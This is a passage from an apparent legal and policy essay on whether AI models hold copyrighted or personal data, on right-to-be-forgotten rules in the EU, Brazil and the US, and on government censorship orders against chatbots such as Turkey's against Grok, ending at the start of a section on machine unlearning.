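The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The English judge was interpreting a statute about imports, while the German judges were interpreting the right of reproduction. The evidence differed even more, because GEMA produced lyrics that had come out of the model, whereas Getty did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. The English judge therefore never had to decide whether a model holds a copy of a particular work it can reproduce. If a claimant in London proved that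 a model could do this, an English court would face the question the Munich court decided for the first time, and it might or might not accept probability values as a copy.

In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the issue a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Getty took the issue to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty would be harsher on developers than the Munich rulings, because a model could infringe due to how the developer made it, even if the developer later deleted the content from the weights.

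The EU's top court may not settle the matter soon. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges, gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but said that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats training as involving acts of reproduction, and describes some of its views on training as provisional. His reading of the exception is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's remark that the exception does not apply at all if developers can't prevent memorisation. His opinion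 does not bind the judges, who had yet to rule when he gave it.

### Are weights personal data?

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. Training splits a name into fragments that also occur in many other words, and the weights record how these fragments relate across the whole training text. No single number refers to a person the way a phone number does. The authority accepted that models sometimes output personal data, but argued that this may be coincidence, and that extracting training data can take more than what counts as reasonable effort under the law. On this view, the accountant could demand changes to the model's outputs but not to the model itself. Unlawful training would still be a breach, but it would not make later use of the model unlawful.

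A hard disk stores a name as pieces that refer to nobody on their own, but it still holds personal data because someone can put the pieces back together. Storing content as fragments therefore doesn't show that a model's weights hold no personal data. A better argument is that recovering the data takes too much effort, because under the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify them.

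The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The opinion calls for case-by-case assessment of models trained on personal data. Such a model is anonymous only if, considering the means reasonably likely to be used, it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The developer has to document why its model meets this test. If the documents do not show this, an authority may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

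A filter can make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but it does not stop someone with access to the weights from extracting it. Anyone can download published weights and run them without the filter, so developers that publish their weights will find it harder to pass a test of whether personal data can be extracted than those that only let users query a hosted model.

For models that fail, the Board says authorities have corrective powers, which they must use proportionately. They can order a developer to delete the data it processed unlawfully or, if necessary, the whole training set or the model itself. The opinion does not bind courts, but it carries more weight than the Hamburg paper because it states the authorities' common position.

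For the accountant, the answer would depend on testing. If the trial report appeared only once in the training files, the model may have retained nothing specific about the accountant, even though it could easily name the minister. An authority could switch off web search and ask about the accountant many times in different ways. Correct details that the model could not have guessed would suggest that the weights hold the data. Failing to get such details would be weaker evidence that the weights don't hold it, since a different prompt might still produce the conviction.

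California's 2024 law on deletion from AI systems, AB 1008, covers personal information in "abstract digital formats". The test is only whether a system is capable of outputting the information, not whether its weights store it, so a developer can't avoid the law by arguing that weights are only numbers. The developer could still argue that a system with a reliable filter is no longer capable of outputting the information.

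The Californian right to delete also covers only information that a business collected from the resident. The law excludes much publicly available information, including facts from widely distributed media and facts that a person has not restricted to a specific audience. If the accountant moved to California, the law would probably not help with a conviction reported in a newspaper. The right is more useful against a developer that trained on its own users' conversations.

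### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority, citing the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

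By then ChatGPT had started searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb objected that the false claim might remain in the model and that Holmen had no way to check. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results about him. Fine-tuning could also affect answers outside Norway.

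It is harder to say what the weights hold in Holmen's case than in GEMA's. Nobody is known to have written that he killed his children, so the model may have had no such text to memorise. It seems to have combined some true details with a common kind of crime story, and it may still tend to produce that story when it answers without searching the web. On the Hamburg view, OpenAI resolves the problem by stopping the output. noyb considers it insufficient to hide a false statement that the company still processes internally, though the French regulator accepts filters in some circumstances.

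The complaint would be stronger if someone showed that the same model still generates the accusation against Holmen without web search. This test would show whether the tendency to generate it is gone or only masked by web search. It would not settle whether a tendency to invent a claim counts as personal data before the model has produced that claim.

### Italy's annulled fine

Enforcement has not settled these questions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT after a data breach in March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The violations included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users properly, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*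 (2025).

The Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The court's full reasoning became available that May. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, citing the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, reports that the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law. OpenAI's victory therefore does not support the view that models contain no personal data. The fine would not have settled the issue either, because a developer can lack a legal basis for collecting training data regardless of what its model's weights contain.

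The jurisdictional point arises from the GDPR's one-stop shop, which has the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment lead cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante began its investigation, but by February 2024, months before the fine, an Irish subsidiary had taken over responsibility for European users' data. Italian law allows no ordinary appeal in such cases, so the Garante can challenge the judgment only in the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law.

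If the ruling stands, a developer may be able to change which authority judges its past conduct by opening an office in another EU country during an investigation. The ruling also affects which authority would handle the accountant's complaint. The accountant could still file it in Paris, but the Irish authority would normally lead any case against OpenAI and would have to apply the Board's test for anonymous models, which the Irish authority had requested.

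## What if one country erases what another keeps on record?

The Irish authority could find that a model's weights contain the accountant's conviction and still refuse to order its erasure. European law weighs a person's wish to leave the past behind against other people's interest in an accurate record, and doesn't always favor the person. Brazilian and American courts require a strong reason to suppress a true statement. A developer may therefore have to stop its model from mentioning the conviction in one country but not in another.

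### The European test

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lists six grounds for erasure. One is withdrawn consent, which rarely helps against a developer that collected newspaper pages without asking anyone. The accountant would more likely argue that the developer processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs them, or would object to the processing. If the accountant objects, the developer must erase the data unless it has overriding legitimate grounds to continue.

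The same article lets a company keep data to the extent necessary for freedom of expression and information, public health, a legal duty or official task, or legal claims. A company may also keep data for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. Higa and colleagues worry that developers could refuse requests by claiming that training on personal data serves the public interest. The word "necessary" makes such refusals harder to justify, because the developer would have to explain why it needs this particular person's data. The exception for legal duties covers only EU and member state law, so a developer under an American order to keep its training files would have to rely on the exception for legal claims.

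Courts worked out most of the balance between privacy and public access in disputes with Google. In 2010 a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, complained that searches for his name led to old newspaper notices about the auction of his home to recover social security debts. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google. In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine is responsible for its own processing of personal data on other people's pages, and may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page is lawful and stays online. Serdaroglu (2025), in *From Search Engines to Large Language Models*, explains that Google's economic interest alone could not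 justify the intrusion. The person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, but less so if the person has a role in public life.

The court applied this to criminal cases in *GC and Others v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019). When someone asks Google to remove a link to a report of old proceedings that no longer matches their situation, Google must consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended and how much time has passed. It must also consider the person's public role and past conduct, the public's current interest and the consequences for the person. Even if Google may keep the link, it must arrange the results so that the current legal position comes first, for example by placing a report of an acquittal above a report of the arrest.

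This ruling only partly fits the accountant's case. The newspaper reported a final conviction, and the report is still correct. The accountant would have a better argument if the conviction had since been removed from the criminal record, because the report would then not reflect the current legal position.

Accuracy comes before any of this balancing. Two managers of an investment group asked Google to remove links to articles that criticised the group's investment model and, they said, contained false claims. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* (2022), a summary of the judgment, freedom of expression carries no weight once a significant part of the information proves to be inaccurate. The person asking must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but they need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected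 to find, and they don't need a court judgment first. Google doesn't have to investigate and may refuse if the evidence leaves room for doubt. The person can then go to a regulator or a court.

### The newspaper's own archive

The accountant could also seek a change to the original article. In 1994 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* named a doctor, "G.", who had driven drunk and caused a crash that killed two people. He received a suspended sentence, and Belgium formally rehabilitated him in 2006. In 2008 *Le Soir* put its archive online, and the article began to appear at the top of search results for his name. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace his name with the letter X.

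In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld that order by twelve votes to five. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects both private life and free expression, and is not an EU body. Its criteria overlap with those in the Google cases, but it also considers how easily the public can access the archive and how the order would affect the press. G. was unknown to the public, no other outlet had covered the crash, and the free online archive had given him what the Belgian court called a "virtual criminal record". His name remained in the printed newspaper.

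The judges treated the integrity of press archives as the guiding principle and had never before upheld a change to a lawful article in a news archive. In an earlier German case, they had accepted a refusal to anonymise reports about two men convicted of murdering a well-known actor, who had themselves approached the press to get their case reopened. A court may order only a measure that suits the person's legitimate aim and restricts the press as little as possible.

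Sixteen organisations, represented by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argued that delisting does less damage than removing the name, because it leaves the article complete, while an article without the name can lose its relevance. They had a point, since G. complained mainly about searches for his name. But he also said there were several search engines and doubted that a technical block would work on all of them. Someone complaining about AI answers would similarly have to deal with several developers. If the newspaper removes the name, any company's AI search tool that later fetches the page will get the anonymous version, although models already trained on the old version won't change.

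The human rights judges also noted that a search engine may have to grant a request that a newspaper can refuse, because publishing is closer to the core of free expression. A Swedish case creates a difficulty for any AI developer that wants to be treated as a newspaper. A company called Legal Newsdesk sold online access to criminal judgments, including one from 2011 against a man known as ND, which stayed available until February 2024. Swedish law exempted the database from the GDPR and left ND only defamation remedies.

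In *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that member states may grant such exemptions only for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary expression. Journalism requires editing or at least an editorial policy, along with fact-checking and professional ethics. The judges did not discuss AI, but a chatbot that generates answers no one checks would be unlikely to qualify. A news publisher's chatbot that works from edited articles would be more likely to. Other developers can still invoke their users' freedom of information against a particular erasure request, as search engine operators do.

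AI developers may also break EU law before anyone asks them to remove anything. The GDPR allows companies to process data about criminal convictions only under official control or where a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The EU's Court of Justice applies this rule to search engines only after a person asks for a link to be removed. If courts don't make the same allowance for AI developers, training on ordinary crime reports could be unlawful from the start.

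### Countries that protect the true record

Brazil once seemed to be moving towards Europe's approach. In 2013 its Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional federal law, recognised a man's "right not to be remembered against his will". The broadcaster Globo had featured him in a programme about a 1993 massacre, although the courts had cleared him years earlier. That same year, the court rejected a similar claim by the family of Aida Curi, whose 1958 murder Globo had also retold.

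The family appealed to the Supreme Federal Court, which decides constitutional questions. In February 2021 it ruled that the constitution does not allow a right to block the disclosure of true, lawfully obtained facts merely because time has passed. The ruling applies to analogue and digital media and binds lower courts, which can still deal with abuses case by case to protect honour, image and privacy.

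The law professor Luca Belli, in *The right to be forgotten is not compatible with the Brazilian Constitution*, links the decision to a history of dictatorship and hidden atrocities, which gives Brazilians a strong interest in bringing the past to light. He thinks the ruling still leaves room for European-style delisting. There was already some precedent for this from 2018, when the Superior Court of Justice partly upheld appeals in a case about a name search. More than a decade after the events, the first result still led to a report of the person's possible involvement in something discreditable, which nobody had proved. Delisting such a report doesn't prevent its publication, so the two decisions can be reconciled.

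American law protects the accountant much less. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a broadcaster that accurately reports a name from public court records. California's courts once let people sue over the exposure of old crimes, but the state's supreme court ended this in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004). The plaintiff, who had served his sentence for helping to cover up a murder, sued over a documentary made more than a decade after the crime. He lost because the facts came from public court records.

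Erasing an official record doesn't oblige news outlets to remove their reports. Connecticut erased a woman's arrest record after prosecutors dropped the charges, and state law allowed her to say that she had never been arrested. She sued several news outlets that kept their reports online. In *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled against her because the reports of her arrest were still true even though her legal status had changed.

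Other countries fall between these positions. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2017 that Google must remove search results only if the person's privacy clearly outweighs the reasons for showing them, and it let Google keep showing reports of a man's arrest for paying a minor for sex. Argentina's Supreme Court refused in 2022 to make Google delist television clips from a 1990s scandal involving Natalia Denegri, by then a well-known media figure. In India, the Delhi High Court told Google in 2021 to delist a judgment acquitting a man of drug charges, but in 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a Madras High Court order to take down another acquittal.

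### When the answer comes from a model

When Google delists a page about a person's fraud conviction, it stops showing the page for searches on the person's name but can still show it for searches on the company or the crime. A chatbot's developer has no search listing to remove and must decide which questions count as searches by name. "Is this person a good accountant?" clearly counts if the user gives the name, but "Who went to prison over the fraud?" does not, even though the answer is the same name. If a user pastes in a newspaper report of the conviction and asks for a summary, leaving the conviction out protects nobody, because the user already has the report.

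In one respect the case for suppression is stronger against a chatbot than against a search engine, because the chatbot writes a profile of a person itself. European judges treat search engines more strictly than newspapers partly because searching for a name helps the user build such a profile.

A chatbot can also add context that a list of links cannot. The duty to put the current legal position first could become a duty to mention how the case ended, for example that the accountant served the sentence and has no later convictions. This would be fairer than mentioning only the fraud, but it might not satisfy a European court. In G.'s case, the Belgian judges rejected adding a note to the article because the stigma would have continued indefinitely.

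A different problem arises when a model merges two people with the same name. It can combine the convicted accountant and a dentist in one paragraph and give the dentist a criminal record. Search results list pages separately, so a reader may notice that the two live in different towns. The dentist has a stronger case under European law than the accountant, because the statement about the dentist is false and freedom of expression cannot justify it. The dentist should also find it easier to prove the error than the investment managers did, because a date of birth or a work history may be enough.

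But a developer that blocks answers about everyone with that name would also hide the dentist's practice from patients. To avoid this, the developer needs to know which person the request concerns, so it has to keep a list of names, identifying details and the facts to be suppressed, including the accountant's conviction.

Removing a name can also damage answers about the event. Most readers can follow the story if a model writes "the company's accountant" instead of the name. But if the model avoids mentioning the accountant at all, it may leave out how the fraud worked or attribute the false entries to another employee, who would then have a stronger complaint than the accountant.

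### Three remedies for the accountant

In the EU, it helps the accountant that they served the sentence long ago and never held a public role. The main difficulty is that the offence was fraud, which has a great deal to do with whether clients should trust an accountant with their money. The Belgian court thought that G.'s work as a doctor did not justify naming him for twenty years, but his offence was drunk driving, which has little to do with medical skill.

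Two English cases from 2018, decided under EU data protection rules, suggest how much a person's current work and conduct could matter. In *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC*, the High Court in London refused to order the delisting of reports about a businessman convicted of conspiracy to account falsely, who was still in business and had shown no remorse. It granted the request of another businessman, who had acknowledged his guilt and whose offence, a conspiracy to intercept communications, had little bearing on his later work. The accountant's request therefore probably depends on whether they still handle other people's money and how they have behaved since.

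In Brazil, the accountant would have to show a specific harm to privacy or honour, not just that the conviction is old, because the report is true and the newspaper obtained the facts lawfully. The accountant could ask for the weaker measure of separating the name from the report. The 2018 decision would help only partly, because it concerned an unproven allegation. In the United States, a defamation claim would fail because the report is true, and a privacy claim would very likely fail because the facts came from court records. The American precedents concern publishers and broadcasters, so a court would have to decide how far they protect a sentence written by a model. Even without that protection, the accountant would need a law that makes repeating a public conviction unlawful.

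The accountant's chances of getting a court to order each remedy would be roughly as follows:

| Remedy | EU | Brazil | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the conviction out of answers to a search by name | Good if the accountant has left the profession, uncertain otherwise | Possible with proof of specific harm | Very poor |
| Answer questions about the fraud without the name | Possible if the first remedy protects too little | Poor | Very poor |
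| Remove the whole affair | Very poor | Very poor | Very poor |

The first remedy is the closest to *Google Spain*. A prospective client who asks about the accountant would not be told about the conviction, while a historian who asks about the fraud would get a full answer. The remedy should cover only the conviction, since refusing to discuss the accountant at all would also hide their qualifications and current work, and might make users suspicious. Anyone who already knows about the fraud could still ask who committed it. That may be acceptable, because European courts have been most concerned about people who search for a name and come across a crime they weren't looking for.

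Answering without the name closes this gap and resembles the order against *Le Soir*. It works well when the person played a small part in the event and the description doesn't identify them. If the company had only one accountant, "the company's accountant" would identify that person to anyone who knew the firm. A chatbot with web search may also undo the remedy by linking to the newspaper's report, which still names the person. The developer would have to remove the link as well, and users would then lose the best source on the affair. This remedy would be wrong for the minister, because the public's interest in the story depends on knowing which minister was involved.

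Full removal would delete the fraud, the company and the trial along with the accountant's name. None of these European rulings supports going that far to separate a person from an old conviction, and *Hurbain* counts against it, since the judges accepted the change to the archive partly because the rest of the article was left intact. Removing the affair from the shared weights would also give the third government most of what it wants, because readers in every country would lose information about both the minister's and the accountant's roles.

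## Which political censorship demands should a developer obey?

The third government in the accountant's case wants readers to find nothing about the fraud, the company or the minister. A court in the minister's country may well order this under a law that parliament properly passed. The developer then has to decide whether a valid order is reason enough to obey and, if not, by what standard it may refuse.

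### Turkey's orders against Grok

Grok answers people who mention its account in posts on X, so anyone can read its replies. In July 2025, after an update loosened its filters on political topics, it answered Turkish users with vulgarities about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X’s AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*, its replies also mocked religion and seemed to glorify Hitler. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened a criminal investigation, the country's first legal action against an AI chatbot, under laws against insulting state figures and religious beliefs. These offences carry up to four years in prison.

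The prosecutor used a different law, Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law (Law No. 5651), to get the posts off the internet. The article allows restrictions on content to protect national security and public order. On 9 July an Ankara criminal court cited both grounds and ordered 50 posts from Grok's account blocked, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. X deleted some of them and hid the others from users in Turkey.

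News reports differ on how far the July orders went. Associated Press' *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok* describes a ban on the chatbot itself, but Turkey's transport and infrastructure minister said the country had not imposed a full ban, though it might. Bianet later reported a separate order banning Grok that never took effect, which may explain the difference. The Global Network Initiative lists Turkey among the countries that block some AI services entirely, but its evidence for Turkey is weak because it cites only a news report of the July ban.

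The court's order applied only to answers Grok had already given. Future answers depended on its developer, xAI, which reversed the change to the filters and said it was now stopping hate speech before Grok posted it. The update had caused an uproar well beyond Turkey, so the Turkish order was probably only a small part of why xAI acted.

In September 2025 a court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, again under Article 8/A. Bianet learned of the order from the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish group that monitors online censorship. Nobody had disclosed which court issued it. The block would have stopped people in Turkey from calling on Grok in their posts, but not from using the chatbot built into X. X had not carried out the order when Bianet reported it. Of these orders, X reportedly obeyed only the one that listed specific posts.

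### Rules and pressure in other countries

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence*. Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, published in October 2025, reports that China licenses models before release, requires training data to reflect "core socialist values" and holds developers strictly liable for what their models generate. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. A developer in China therefore has to guess what officials would object to before it receives an order, and its safest choice is to block more than the law forbids.

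In India the pressure has been less formal. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described his policies that way. A junior minister said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. In March the IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable AI models to Indian users, but dropped the requirement two weeks later.

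American officials have also tried to influence chatbots' political answers. The Global Network Initiative notes that a Missouri attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias. It also describes "jawboning", in which officials use the threat of regulation to get changes that no law requires. A company can't appeal against informal pressure as it could against a court order, and it may give in without anyone outside knowing.

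### The human rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". This right belongs to a chatbot's users rather than the chatbot itself. The treaty allows a state to restrict this freedom if the restriction passes a three-part test, which the UN Human Rights Committee explained in General Comment No. 34 (2011).

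The first part is legality. The restriction must be based on a publicly available law that is precise enough for people to know what they may do. A phone call from an official fails this requirement, whatever its purpose.

The restriction must also have a legitimate aim. Article 19 has a closed list of these aims, which includes the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals, but not protecting a government from embarrassment.

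Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The state must show a specific threat and "a direct and immediate connection" between that threat and the expression, and it must choose the least intrusive measure that would work. As the Global Network Initiative acknowledges, states have significant but limited discretion to judge which activities affect the permitted aims.

Article 20 of the same treaty goes further and requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

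### An insult and an incitement

Suppose a Turkish court orders a developer to stop its model from insulting the president. The order is based on published law, but "insult" is vague, so the developer can't tell whether its model may call the president corrupt or summarise a newspaper article that does. People affected by Turkish orders also may not learn the reasons for them. Bianet's *Turkey blocks X account of rights advocate monitoring online censorship* (2026) quotes Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor who tracks such orders for İFÖD. He said he didn't know which decision had blocked his own account, or on what grounds.

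Protecting the president's reputation is a legitimate aim, but the Ankara court relied on national security and public order, and it is hard to see how a chatbot's vulgar jokes threaten either. The order has even more trouble meeting the necessity requirement. In General Comment No. 34, the Committee says that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, that an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty, and that laws should not punish an insult more severely because of who the target is. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated freedom of expression by convicting a man of this same offence over Facebook posts, and said that Turkey should bring the law into line with the European Convention.

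A general ban on insulting the president therefore fails the test. The July order is easier to defend because it covered only 50 listed posts, and crude abuse adds little to political debate. The September order is much harder to defend because it would have blocked Grok's whole account, including every harmless answer.

A developer should obey some orders against incitement. Suppose a mob is attacking a minority's homes, and a court orders the developer to stop its model from writing posts that urge people to join in. The developer should obey because the order protects other people's lives, the posts are directly connected to the violence, and Article 20 obliges the state to prohibit such speech. The developer's own rules very likely forbid such posts already.

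The UN's Rabat Plan of Action (2012) gives six factors for recognising incitement: the context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content, its reach and the likelihood of harm. Two are hard to apply to a model, which has no standing in a community and arguably no intent. A court would have to consider the user who asked for the text and how many others could get it.

Even a justified order can block too much. If it also stopped the model from describing the attacks, people nearby would lose information they need to stay safe. If it blocked every example of incitement, a student could no longer learn from the model what Rwandan radio broadcast during the 1994 genocide. Some governments label peaceful protest as incitement, so a developer should judge an order by the answers it would block.

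The third government's order fails the test. Protecting the minister's reputation is a legitimate aim, but the newspaper's account is true and concerns a public official. Hiding it from everyone is also far from the least intrusive option, since the minister could reply in public.

### What the standards expect of companies

The treaty binds only states. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover companies but are not legally binding. Under Principle 23, a company should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever it operates. If the two conflict, it should look for ways to honour the principles of human rights. The official commentary adds that the company should do so as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate its efforts. The company should also treat the risk of contributing to gross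 human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance.

A company that carries out every order without question falls short of this standard, but Principle 23 doesn't require companies to break the law. It doesn't specify how much a company should risk, and most of the disagreement is about that.

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, has more specific commitments. Its member companies promise to respect users' freedom of expression when a government's removal demand conflicts with international standards. An annex to the 2025 brief applies this promise to AI. A company should assess a demand's legality, legitimacy and necessity, interpret it narrowly, challenge it if it is disproportionate, and make sure that both sides document it. The company should also tell users which laws affect the service and, where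 the law allows, notify them when a government restricts it. It should decide in advance what to do when an official won't put a demand in writing, a step that would have helped Google in the Gemini episode.

The brief also advises governments to be wary of restricting training data to control a model's outputs. Such rules are likely to have disproportionate effects, and mistakes are hard to correct because the model must be retrained. Limits on outputs can be narrower, though the brief says they should target only illegal content.

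### Obey, refuse or comply narrowly

Some companies say they should obey all valid local law. One argument for this is that a country's citizens can vote out a parliament that passes a bad law, whereas Turkish voters have no such power over xAI. Another is that democracies set different limits on speech. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States does not, and few people would want an American developer to overrule German law.

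This reasoning is much weaker when courts issue orders that the people affected can't effectively contest. Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) reports that İFÖD counted orders against at least 4,947 accounts from September to November 2026, including 2,810 in November. Some concerned gambling or obscenity, but İFÖD says mass orders against political content were a major factor. Voters also can't easily correct a bad law if the orders hide the opposition. In August 2026 X blocked an account belonging to the presidential campaign of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival.

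A stricter position is to obey only orders that meet human rights standards. Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026) reports that 21 organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Article 19, called on platforms to resist orders that the groups say violate freedom of expression. A company that does so is applying a standard Turkey has accepted, since Turkey ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 2003 and its constitution gives human rights treaties priority over conflicting statutes. The argument is weaker for China, which signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

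Critics reply that a company has no mandate to overrule a national law. Even if Turkey has accepted the test, a developer's lawyers in San Francisco have neither the authority nor the local knowledge to decide what public order in Turkey requires. They also work for a business that may find it easier to defend free expression in a small market than in a large one. Applying the test consistently would also be difficult. German law punishes some insults more severely when the target is a politician, which General Comment No. 34 discourages, but a developer would be unlikely to defy a German court over it.

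The charge is partly right, since a company's legal opinion doesn't have the standing of a judgment. But a company that refuses an order is only declining to do the censoring itself. The law stays in force, and the state can still fine the company or block its service. Anyone who takes this position has to be ready for a possible block.

A third approach is to comply narrowly in order to stay available, as X did when a Turkish court ordered a block on Istanbul Mayor İmamoğlu's candidacy account. According to Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu’s candidacy account* (2026), X blocked the account, which had about 225,700 followers, only in Turkey. It also published the order and challenged it in court. People in Turkey could still use the rest of X. OpenAI's planned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates involves a similar compromise.

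But small concessions can add up. X had also blocked İmamoğlu's main account, which had nearly 10 million followers, in May 2025, and its legal challenge to that order did not prevent the second one fifteen months later. People who look for an account that X has withheld can see that something is missing, but a chatbot's answer about Turkish politics can leave out İmamoğlu and still look complete. A developer that complies narrowly therefore needs to tell users that it has withheld something.

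The last option is to refuse and accept a block. Users then know that the state has taken the service away, and the developer doesn't help to disguise censorship as an ordinary answer. If several companies refuse, governments also learn that threats don't work. But a block mostly harms users who never asked about the president. A student loses help with chemistry homework and may switch to a local chatbot that censors more. A block can also last a long time, as when Turkey kept the gaming platform Roblox blocked for nearly two years, until June 2026.

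Narrow compliance seems the best default when a written order requires silence on a defined subject in one country and the developer can tell users about the restriction. This includes some orders that fail the Article 19 test, which the developer should contest while it complies. The case for complying weakens if the order forbids any notice or covers so much that the remaining answers mislead people, and most clearly if a government wants the model to say something false. A developer should refuse to make the model say false things, even if it loses that country's market. Users who learn that the chatbot can't discuss the minister can look elsewhere, but they have no reason to if it tells them falsely that the court acquitted the accountant.

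### What companies and governments disclose

Outsiders can judge whether a company complies narrowly only if they know which demands it receives and how it responds. OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, requires removal requests to come in writing from an official government email address, explain their legal basis and identify the content unambiguously (OpenAI, 2026). The company then assesses whether the content breaks its rules, whether the demand has a legal basis and how it would affect users' human rights.

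Under the policy, OpenAI notifies users before giving their data to a government, except in emergencies and some other cases, but when a government asks it to remove content, it only reserves the right to notify them.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data but gives no figure for removal requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports 2 government requests for the content of conversations and 20 for other account data in the second half of 2025. Its report has no category for removals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers to publish what they do in response to government orders, as OpenAI explains in a letter accompanying its 2025 report under the act. Because this is an EU law, people in Turkey or India can't count on similar figures.

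Governments disclose even less. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review difficult content decisions, sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. It asked whether they had told AI companies to produce or withhold particular information, or to promote or avoid particular opinions. No agency supplied the information, according to *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026). Asare-Kyei is a board member and says Meta had no role in the research.

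Most of the agencies said they had no such information or no relevant policy. India's IT ministry was among them, despite its instructions to platforms in 2024. A public rebuke like the one over Gemini may also leave no record that an agency could release. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence and trade secrets, and refused again when the board appealed. The commission didn't deny making demands of AI companies, though its refusal doesn't prove that it made any.

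## Can one item be deleted from a trained model?

Suppose the Irish authority finds that a model's weights contain the accountant's conviction and orders the developer to delete it. The developer can be sure of deleting it by retraining the model from scratch without the newspaper's report or any other text that mentions the conviction. Some methods that take less computation work only if the developer prepared for them before training. The others usually stop the model from mentioning the conviction but don't reliably remove it from the weights.

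Deletion from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning, can be exact or approximate. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same files produce different weights, and comparing two models can't prove a deletion. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define unlearning as exact when training on an item and then removing it leads to the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as never training on it. Approximate unlearning only has to produce a model that behaves much like one that never saw the item.

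### Training again from the start

To retrain, the developer has to find the trial report in its training data, along with reprints, quotations and forum posts that mention the conviction. It then deletes them, trains a new model from random weights, and repeats the fine-tuning and testing. If the developer misses a reprint, the new model may still learn about the conviction from it.

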